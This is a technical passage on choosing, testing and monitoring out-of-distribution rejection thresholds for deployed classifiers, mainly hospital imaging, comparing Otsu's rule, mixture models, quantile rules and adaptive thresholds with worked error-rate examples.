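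These figures measure how well DART ranks images, not how many ID images fell below Otsu's threshold at each share, which a hospital using that threshold would need to know. At an OOD share of 1%, a batch of 200 contains two OOD images on average, and 13% of randomly drawn batches contain none. A ranking learned from earlier batches can still work on such batches, but a threshold recomputed for each batch would be based on almost no OOD scores.

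Varied OOD inputs are also a problem, because a single prototype has to represent all of them. DART still did well with two kinds of OOD image in the stream, but its AUROC fell to 68% with five.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also splits batches with OWTTT's criterion. Its main tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images. When the ratio of OOD to ID images was varied from 1:1 down to 1:5, the method's overall accuracy held steady. Even the lowest ratio gives an OOD share of 17%, which is still high for many streams. Neither these tests nor DART's include a stream without OOD inputs, and of the methods described here, only AdaND makes special provision for one.

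Even with balanced data, the split's success depended heavily on the images. When Lin and colleagues applied it to a network that did not adapt, it caught 100% of noise images with one in-distribution dataset and 41% with another.

### Estimating the size of each group

A mixture model can correct Otsu's neglect of group size. It treats the stream's scores as draws from two distributions and estimates the share of each along with its mean and spread. With normal distributions, the usual fitting method is expectation–maximisation:

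1. Start with a guess for the two means, the two variances and the OOD share.
2. For each score, use these values to calculate the probability that it came from the OOD distribution.
3. Recalculate the means, variances and share, counting each score towards both groups in proportion to these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) use this model in UniEnt, the method described in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. They treat an input as ID if its estimated probability of being ID is at least one half. A second version weights each input by that probability instead of splitting the inputs into two groups, so a doubtful input has little influence in either direction.

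If the fit is correct in the running example, the probability reaches one half at the threshold with the fewest errors. With 5% OOD inputs, that threshold is −2.43, compared with −0.22 for Otsu's rule. The operator can also choose a different cut-off to reflect how serious each type of error is. Gao and colleagues built their test batches from equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so their results do not show how large this advantage is on an unbalanced stream.

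A mixture model does not give a well-defined OOD share when no OOD inputs arrive. Two identical normal distributions fit a single normal distribution perfectly, whatever share each has. The fitted share, and any threshold based on it, then depends on the starting guess and on chance irregularities in the sample. γGMM, the share estimator described earlier, has the same problem and requires the user to specify the probability that a stream contains no anomalies.

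Minimum-error thresholding is a quicker alternative. Like Otsu's rule, it tries every threshold and measures the two groups, but it minimises

ω₀ ln σ₀² + ω₁ ln σ₁² − 2(ω₀ ln ω₀ + ω₁ ln ω₁)

The last part favors groups of unequal size, so the formula no longer penalizes a threshold for producing a small OOD group. With means 4 apart and 5% OOD inputs, the formula gives a threshold of −2.9, close to the best threshold of −2.74. This rejects 0.2% of ID inputs, while Otsu's rule rejects 27%. On a large sample from a single normal distribution, the formula's lowest value is at the edge of the scores, so the threshold rejects almost nothing.

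It does badly when the groups overlap as much as they do in the running example. With 5% OOD inputs, it chooses about −3.3 and accepts more than 80% of them. With 50%, its lowest value is again at the edge, so it finds no split, although Otsu's rule finds the best one. This happens because the formula measures each group after the threshold has cut off its tail, which makes both groups look narrower than the distributions they came from. Expectation–maximisation avoids this by letting each score belong partly to both groups.

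ProSub combines a mixture model with labelled ID data. The model uses beta distributions, which cover scores between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. In every training step, ProSub includes labelled ID examples when it estimates the ID distribution, which helps identify which group is ID. It then assigns each unlabelled image to a group at random, using the image's estimated probability of being ID. An image with a 70% chance of being ID counts as ID in about 70% of the steps.

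Wallin and colleagues compared this with Otsu's rule by changing only how the system decided which images were ID. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data, with 2,500 labels, and CIFAR-10 as OOD data:

| How the system split the data | Accuracy on ID classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Otsu's rule | 70.75% | 0.67 |
| Probabilities as weights | 74.01% | 0.97 |
| Random assignment by probability | 74.11% | 0.97 |

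Half of the unlabelled images were ID, so unequal group sizes cannot explain the gap. Early in training, when the two sets of scores overlapped heavily, Otsu's threshold was too low and accepted many OOD images. The network then learned to treat them as ID, which made later splits worse. The comparison is strong evidence against hard splits inside a training loop, but it doesn't measure how the two approaches would perform on a fixed detector. ProSub also had the true ID share as an input, although Wallin and colleagues report that the exact value of this share was not critical.

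### When the scores are skewed

Lin and colleagues object to UniEnt's model because neither the ID nor the OOD scores in their histograms followed a symmetric normal curve. This matters most when the ID scores have a long lower tail, which a normal curve fits badly. The model's second component may then fit that tail.

Suppose that a hospital receives only ID scans. 80% of them are easy to recognise and have scores with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.6. The other 20% come from a harder class, with mean −1.4 and standard deviation 1. Together they have mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, as in the running example, but with a long lower tail. A mixture of two normal distributions fits these scores perfectly, and its second component is the harder class. A scan is equally likely to belong to either component at a score of −0.86. Using that score as the threshold rejects 16% of all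 scans and 70% of those in the harder class.

Replacing the mixture model with a plain split, as Lin and colleagues do, does not remove the problem. On the same scans, Otsu's rule gives a threshold of about −0.56 and rejects 21%. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Tent with a plain split does better than UniEnt on nearly every benchmark. But UniEnt also trains the model to be less confident on inputs it classifies as OOD, so the results do not isolate the effect of the split.

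In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of images that each method placed in the correct group, using distorted versions of four ID datasets. The table's middle column shows results for k-means with two groups, which has the same objective as Otsu's rule. The last column shows results for the best threshold on the same energy scores, found using the true labels.

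| ID data | Gaussian mixture | K-means on energy scores | Best threshold on energy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.2% | 56.8% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet | 55.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% |

On the first three datasets, the plain split comes within about four percentage points of the best threshold. Most of the errors there come from the score, so a better threshold would remove few of them. On ImageNet, a better threshold would improve both automatic methods by about ten points. The mixture's lead on CIFAR-100, where it beats the "best" threshold, may reflect a different score, since UniEnt's published version uses similarity to class prototypes. Zhao and colleagues followed UniEnt's set-up, which uses balanced batches, so the table doesn't show how the methods perform when OOD inputs are rare.

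### Checks before trusting a split

An operator can first test whether the scores have two peaks. Hartigan's dip test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. A large gap is evidence of at least two peaks. In the running example, the stream has two peaks only if the OOD share is between about 44% and 56%. At 5%, the OOD scans only thicken the lower tail, and the test would give the hospital good reason not to rely on a split.

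Even if the scores pass the test, the operator should check that the threshold falls in the dip between the two peaks. With means 4 apart, two peaks exist whenever the OOD share is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. At 5%, the dip is near −3, but Otsu's threshold is −0.61, well up the side of the ID peak. Locating the dip takes a lot of data, because the lower peak is only about 23% higher than the bottom of the dip. A second peak may also consist of ID inputs, for example from a new scanner or a difficult class, so someone should look at a few of the inputs in it.

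Minimum-error thresholding can also fail when two identical scores at the bottom of a batch form a group with zero variance, which makes the formula's value minus infinity. A mixture model can collapse onto a few scores in the same way. Requiring a minimum group size of, say, 30 scores prevents this, but in a batch of 200 it also rules out finding an OOD share below 15%. The hospital should pool several batches before applying such a limit.

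The minimum does not catch Otsu's typical error, because Otsu's method splits a clean stream into two large groups. An upper limit on the rejected share is more useful in that case. If a hospital is confident that fewer than one scan in ten is OOD, it should distrust a threshold that rejects 44% of the stream.

If the hospital can obtain confirmed ID scans, it should test the whole procedure on them alone. Otsu's rule would reject about half of them in the running example and 21% in the skewed one, where a Gaussian mixture would reject 16%. A procedure that rejects many of these scans will also raise many false alarms whenever OOD scans stop arriving.

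The hospital should then apply the threshold it obtained from the real stream to the same ID scans. If 5% of the stream is OOD, it would find that the threshold of −0.22 rejects 41% of the ID scans. This percentage directly estimates the false rejection rate, without any assumption about the shape of the scores or the OOD share. The ID scans must come from current conditions.

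## Choosing a rule, testing it and watching it in service

A hospital that can run these checks has confirmed in-distribution scans, and it can usually use them to set a better threshold than it would get by splitting the observed scores. The right rule depends on which error the hospital has promised to limit and what other data it can collect.

### Matching the rule to the data

1. Decide which error has a limit. If neither does, state how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection.
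2. For a limit on false rejections, use the ID quantile rule with confirmed ID inputs from current conditions. It needs no knowledge of OOD inputs.
3. For a limit on false acceptances, multiply the number of inputs that experts can label by a cautious guess at the OOD share. If the result is comfortably above 59, random labels can support a 5% limit with 95% confidence.
4. If the budget is smaller, or if there is a cost ratio but no limit, start from the ID quantile threshold and spend the labels on inputs that score close to it.
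5. If nobody can label inputs but the OOD share comes from a source worth trusting, subtract the ID part of the stream to estimate both error rates. Simply reject the expected share only if there are no confirmed ID inputs to subtract.
6. If there is nothing but a large batch of traffic, split the scores, provided they pass the checks for two peaks. Replace that threshold as soon as someone has confirmed some ID inputs.

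Labeling 1,000 random inputs yields about 50 OOD inputs when π is 5% and about 10 when π is 1%, so many hospitals will end up at step 4.

A new site may have few ID inputs as well. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) studies software that outlines organs in CT scans. It proposes trials of a workflow that sets thresholds on about 25 labelled local cases and leaves some organs to manual review. With the ID quantile rule, 25 scans are just enough to target a 5% false rejection rate. The threshold would be the lowest of the 25 scores, and the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 14%.

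Some hospitals will want to limit both errors. In the running example, no threshold keeps both at 5%, because one limit requires a threshold of −1.645 or lower and the other requires −0.685 or higher. To meet both limits, the two means would have to be at least 3.29 apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. With a weaker score, the hospital has to relax one of the limits.

The next table compares the rules on the running example. Each cell gives the false rejection rate and then the false acceptance rate.

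| Rule | π = 0 | π = 0.05 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID quantile, 5% target | 5%, no OOD inputs | 5%, 25% | 5%, 25% |
| Labelled inputs, 5% limit on false acceptances | 25%, no OOD inputs | 25%, 5% | 25%, 5% |
| Expected proportion, always 5% | 5%, no OOD inputs | 2%, 39% | 0.02%, 90% |
| Expected proportion, always correct | 0%, no OOD inputs | 2%, 39% | 12%, 12% |
| Otsu's rule | 50%, no OOD inputs | 41%, 2% | 12%, 12% |

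These figures assume very large samples. With only 59 OOD labels, the second rule would reject about half of all ID inputs. At π = 0, the rule also needs OOD labels from an earlier period, because no OOD inputs are arriving.

Only the first two rules have error rates that stay the same when the OOD share changes. Which of them does less harm depends on how harmful each type of error is. Suppose π is 5% and a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection. Per 1,000 scans, the ID quantile rule then does as much harm as 294 false rejections, the labelled rule as much as 284, the expected-proportion rule and Otsu's rule about 400 each, and the best possible threshold 238. If both errors are equally harmful, the expected-proportion rule is the best of the four, with harm equal to 38 false rejections. The labelled rule is then far worse than accepting every scan, at 237 compared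 with 50.

### An acceptance test before release

The test should imitate the conditions of use:

1. Freeze the classifier, the image processing, the score and the threshold. If the system recomputes its threshold in service, freeze the rule and its settings.
2. Apply the system to new ID inputs from the site and to several OOD sets that nobody used in building it. Keep the same threshold throughout, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise.
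3. Mix these inputs into streams with different OOD shares, including zero, and let the OOD inputs arrive in bursts in some of them.
4. Repeat the test with ID inputs from another scanner, another protocol or poorer images.
5. Report both error rates for each set separately, with confidence intervals.

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends a similar order of steps for each new site. The developers freeze the network and put different patients in the calibration and test groups. They then choose the threshold to meet a target fixed in advance, and evaluate it once on the untouched test group.

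Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show why the OOD sets must be new. They trained detectors on OOD images and found that the detectors had learned to recognise the particular collections those images came from. They tested the detectors on other images from the same collections and on a collection left out of training. With ImageNet as ID data, the AUROC of a linear detector fell from 98.9% in the first test to 91.7% in the second. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal spread, the false acceptance rate at the usual 95% setting would rise from about 5% to about 38%. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% reached by a score that had never used OOD data.

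Using a designated validation set to tune a single constant in the score did no such damage. That is reassuring about the constant but provides little evidence about thresholds, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

The choice of test sets matters too. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that when the score is an image's highest similarity to any class name, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts between 93.7% and 99.3% of images from the usual OOD collections. A random score would separate the two groups about as well. Images with a new label can still look much like ID images, so a hospital's test sets should include the OOD inputs that most resemble its own classes.

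A developer with no OOD test sets can hold out classes from training and use them as OOD inputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OOD-SEG*, divide the patients and the classes of a surgical image collection into four groups each. Each of the 16 tests uses patients and classes that the network has not seen. They choose the threshold with the highest average of the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs rejected. On a set of dental images, the AUROC of their best method ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on which classes they held out, so a single test could easily mislead.

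Varying the share of OOD inputs matters mainly for a rule that recomputes its threshold from the stream. For Otsu's rule, the most revealing test is a stream with no OOD inputs.

### What happens to a frozen threshold elsewhere

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues ran much of this test on software already in use at a cancer centre (*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, 2026). The software outlines the liver in CT scans, and the detectors are meant to flag scans on which it fails. Detecting these failures is a different task from finding unknown classes, but it raises the same threshold problem. The researchers set each threshold on 400 patients, then applied it unchanged to 400 other patients at the centre and to 100 patients from 69 outside sites.

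The best detector's AUROC rose from 0.97 at the centre to 1.00 outside, but its false rejection rate also rose, from 12% to 23%. The score separated good outlines from bad ones better outside the centre, but the threshold was wrong for the outside data.

The detector caught all 13 failures at the centre and all 5 outside it. The published confidence intervals run from 100% to 100% because the researchers calculated them by resampling the same few cases, all of which the detector had caught. Binomial intervals run from 75% to 100% for the 13 failures and from 48% to 100% for the 5, so the outside data are compatible with a detector that misses half of all failures.

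A frozen threshold can fail much more badly. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that search a gallery of faces and must first decide whether the person is in it. Enrolled people are the ID inputs and strangers are the OOD inputs. On good photographs, a threshold of 0.495 rejected almost no enrolled people and accepted almost no strangers. When the researchers reduced the photographs to 14 by 14 pixels, the same threshold recognised only 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled people as enrolled. It still accepted no strangers, so a test that measured only false acceptances would have shown no errors.

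The best threshold varied from 0.296 to 0.519 across 36 combinations of gallery and image quality, mostly because of image quality. Pangelinan and colleagues write that operators must derive a new threshold for each deployment, and that even this is not enough if the quality of the next image is unknown. On the worst images, even the best threshold was right only 63% to 72% of the time, so the score itself caused much of the loss in accuracy.

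The researchers' alternative is to run ten separately trained networks and accept a face only if all ten match it to the same person. On degraded images, this method's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the best threshold's, without any adjustment for image quality. However, it accepted only 28% to 46% of enrolled people on the worst images. The evidence is also limited because the researchers artificially degraded good mugshots and used only photographs of Black men.

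Other medical studies give similar advice. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* recommends against using the same threshold for film and digital mammograms. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection* calls for acceptance tests on the receiving clinic's own machines. Its best model placed 64% of skull landmarks within 2 mm on familiar X-rays, but on X-rays from another source, models placed only 6% to 17% that accurately.

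### Results that should stop a release

A release should stop if the upper end of the confidence interval for false acceptances exceeds the stated limit on any OOD set that the site expects to encounter. A good average over all the sets does not make up for a failure on one. Too little data is also a reason to stop. If the system rejects all 20 OOD scans in a test, the true false acceptance rate could still be 14%, so the test does not show that the system meets a 5% limit.

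The release should also stop if doctors would not have time to review the false rejections from a stream without OOD inputs, either now or after a change the site expects, such as a new scanner.

If nobody has set a limit, the system must at least do less harm than accepting every input or rejecting every input would. A developer who changes the threshold after a failed test needs new OOD sets for the next test, because the old sets have influenced the design.

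### Two thresholds with review between them

So far, rejecting a scan has meant that a doctor reads it. Some systems could handle the clearest rejections automatically, for example by requesting a new scan. Such a system can use two thresholds. It accepts inputs that score above the upper one, automatically rejects those below the lower one, and sends only those in between to a person.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated this for a system that sorts inputs into two classes. In each run they drew 10,000 scores between 0 and 1, each the probability that an input is positive. In the main setting, half came from a distribution concentrated near 0 and half from one concentrated near 1. They paired 30 lower thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50 with 30 upper ones from 0.50 to 0.99 and ran each of the 900 pairs 100 times.

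With 20% of inputs under review, the best combination reached an F1 score of about 0.93. The same distributions imply a score of about 0.88 without review. Each further review is less likely to correct an error, because a reviewer finds one half of the time when the predicted label has a probability of 0.5, but only one time in ten when it has a probability of 0.9.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to a working system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. They calculated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. They had no correct answers to compare with, so this figure assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. An overconfident system would produce an equally high F1 score. Since classifiers can be very confident about OOD inputs, the review band should use the OOD score rather than the classifier's confidence.

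The same trade-off appears in the running example. Suppose π is 5% and the system automatically rejects scans that score below −2.33, which are 1% of ID scans and half of OOD scans. Suppose also that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Upper threshold | Scans under review, per 1,000 | OOD scans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1.645 | 51 | 25% |
| −1.14 | 131 | 12% |
| −0.685 | 247 | 5% |
| 0 | 490 | 1% |

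Each additional OOD scan caught requires about 12 extra reviews when going from the first row to the second, and about 120 when going from the third row to the last.

If a review costs c_R, it is worth making on an input that the system would otherwise accept when

P(OOD | s) × c_FA > c_R

On an input that the system would otherwise reject automatically, it is worth making when

P(ID | s) × c_FR > c_R

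where c_FR is now the harm of turning away an ID input without anyone having looked at it. The two thresholds lie where these expressions become equalities. If reviews are expensive enough, no input satisfies either condition and a single threshold remains.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they miss a tenth of the OOD scans in the band, the 5% in the third row becomes 9.5%. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* shows how much reviewer accuracy can matter in breast cancer screening when software rules out some mammograms and radiologists read the rest. If the radiologists find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the remaining images, the software can remove about 36% of the reading work without increasing missed cancers overall. If they find 70%, it can remove about 53%.

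Frequent false alarms can make reviewers less careful. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites drug-safety systems in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of alerts, some of which may have been useful. In the paper's own tests, 25% to 66% of alerts were correct, depending on how unusual the case was.

### What the rejection rate reveals

Once the system is running, the quantity that costs nothing to observe is the share of inputs it rejects, R. Write FRR and FAR for the false rejection and false acceptance rates. In these terms, the mixture equation given earlier becomes

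R = (1 − π) · FRR + π · (1 − FAR)

Solving for the OOD share gives

π = (R − FRR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

Suppose FRR is 5% and the system rejects 12% of the stream. If it rejected every OOD input, π would be 0.07/0.95, or 7.4%. Any false acceptances make the denominator smaller and π larger, so 7.4% is the minimum. With the running example's FAR of 25%, π is 0.07/0.70, or 10%. R alone gives no useful maximum, because the stream could contain many OOD inputs that the system accepts.

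Counting error also adds uncertainty. In a week with 1,000 scans, an observed rate of 12% could reflect a true rate of about 10% to 14%. With FAR at 25%, the OOD share could then be from 7% to 13%.

The calculation also assumes that FRR has not changed. In the earlier example of a new scanner, a fall of 0.47 in every ID score also produced an R of 12%, with no OOD inputs. A small audit can tell the two explanations apart. If 10% of the stream is OOD, about 63% of rejected scans are OOD, whereas none are if the new scanner is the only cause. In the first case, a doctor who reads five randomly chosen rejected scans has a less than 1% chance of finding no OOD scans. Mixtures of the two causes need larger audits.

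Auditing the accepted scans takes far more reading. In the first case, about 3% of accepted scans are OOD, so a doctor would have to read about 105 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A falling rejection rate can be a bad sign even if ID scores stay the same. If OOD scans become harder to detect and their average score rises from −2.33 to −1.5, the rejection rate drops from 12% to 9%, while the share of OOD scans accepted rises from 25% to 56%. The rate can also stay level because two changes cancel out, for example if OOD scans stop arriving in the same week that a new scanner starts to lower ID scores.

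An alarm on R needs its own threshold. At 1,000 scans a week, a limit three standard deviations above the usual 12% is about 15%. A fall of 0.5 in ID scores would raise R to 19% and trigger the alarm almost at once. Smaller changes take longer to detect. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) found that, for a detector of manipulated entries in networks of accounts and posts, gradual change in legitimate data raised the false alarm rate at a frozen threshold from 5% to 6.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on another. In the hospital, a rise to 7.1% would bring R to about 14%, and the alarm would take about seven weeks on average to go off.

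No single limit for such an alarm suits every site. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tested alarm limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 runs, and none detected the change every time. At 6 standard deviations, one of the three cohorts produced all 27 false alarms, and another accounted for seven of the eight missed changes. The study recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and calibrating the limit on the site's own data.

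### Fixed, reset and adapting thresholds

When an alarm has a real cause, the operator must decide whether to move the threshold. Three common policies are to keep it fixed, reset it periodically using newly confirmed ID inputs, or let software adjust it continuously. The table compares them on a stream with 5% OOD inputs, where the software always rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of recent traffic. Each cell gives the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate, both measured after the system has had time to respond.

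| Event | Fixed | Reset on new ID inputs | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5%, 25% | 5%, 25% | 2%, 39% |
| A new scanner lowers ID scores by 0.5 | 13%, 25% | 5%, 43% | 3%, 53% |
| The OOD share rises to 20% | 5%, 25% | 5%, 25% | 0.1%, 76% |
| Someone adds junk inputs, 4% of the stream | 5%, 25% | 5%, 25% | 0.1%, 80% |

In the second row, resetting the threshold brings false rejections back to 5% but raises false acceptances from 25% to 43%, because ID scores from the new scanner are closer to OOD scores. Whether to reset therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as the original choice of threshold did.

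The adapting threshold also rejects 5% of the stream whatever happens, so the events it responds to no longer show up in R. An operator who uses one should keep recording what the old fixed threshold would have rejected.

Adaptive thresholds respond fastest, but using a shorter window to speed up the response makes them less precise. At the example hospital, a window of the latest 1,000 scans is completely replaced in a week, but sampling error alone would move the false rejection rate of a clean stream between roughly 4% and 6%. A window of 10,000 scans keeps the rate steadier but takes ten weeks to be replaced.

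Recalibrating every month using only accepted scans would also raise the hospital's false rejections to 46% after twelve months, through the compounding described earlier. ASAT's updates avoid this because experts label rejected inputs too.

The best evidence on accumulated errors comes from systems that adapt the classifier's weights, so it applies to thresholds only by analogy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tests such systems on long streams of increasingly distorted photographs. On the hardest stream, a model that adapted without interruption ended with an accuracy of 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for a model that never adapted. Resetting the adapting model to its original state at fixed intervals gave 9.8%, and resetting parts of it whenever its predictions became concentrated in a few classes gave 17.1%. Fixed resets did slightly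 worse than no resets with another adaptation method when the distortions changed at irregular times.

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) disagrees with Lim and colleagues about one case, a newer type of network on the hardest stream. It found that resets triggered by crowded predictions lowered accuracy from 24% to 16%, whereas Lim and colleagues had found that they raised it from 14% to 28% with the same network and adaptation method. The two studies used different samples of the benchmark, which may explain the conflict. The later study suggests that a reset does harm when the original model is itself nearly useless on the new data. For a threshold, this means recalibrating on current inputs rather than simply restoring the old value.

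Automatic corrections for drift are not yet a good substitute for new ID data. Balachandran adjusted old calibration data to match the drifted stream. This recovered about 75% of the lost performance when the adjustment used the true means and variances, but only about 38% when it estimated them from the stream.

The last row of the table covers deliberate interference. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) models an attacker who controls a fixed share of the inputs and chooses them while watching the system learn. The attacker needs no skill to lower the adapting threshold. Junk inputs with very low scores use up most of the 5% that the system rejects, so the threshold falls until it accepts 80% of the real OOD inputs. The junk cannot move a fixed threshold, and it can affect a reset only if someone confirms it as ID.

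Drift alarms may not expose such an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) studied attacks on software that monitors networks of connected devices. When researchers corrupted some of the training labels, none of the drift alarms coincided with a corrupted example.

Some events, most clearly a new version of the model, call for resetting the threshold at once, whatever the policy. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six candidate models for deciding when to offer a user help, and the threshold that gave 2% false alarms differed more than threefold between them. Bennett and colleagues warn that recalibrating after an update also means finding failures again, which takes longer the rarer they are.

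*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that lets customers of Cisco's security products keep their thresholds when teams retrain the models, which they do constantly. After each update, the method converts the new scores to a scale on which every value corresponds to the same false alarm rate as before. In a test on held-out data, for nominal rates between 0.1% and 10%, the actual rate differed from the nominal rate by at most 2.3% of the nominal rate. The conversion uses only harmless inputs, so like the ID quantile rule it fixes the false rejection rate, while the false acceptance rate still depends on the new model.

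Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Transductive Threshold Calibration in Open-World Recognition*, point out that calibrating each site separately becomes impractical for a supplier with a thousand customers. They train a second network to estimate the error rates at every threshold from a customer's unlabelled data. Customers then don't have to label data for calibration, but the supplier still needs labelled examples to train the network, and a customer needs an audit to find out whether the estimates are accurate at its site.

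A hospital that lets software move the threshold can limit the harm by requiring a person to approve any change beyond a set range. In the running example, a threshold floor of −1.9 would keep false acceptances below 34% no matter how many junk inputs arrived, as long as the scores of real OOD inputs stayed the same.
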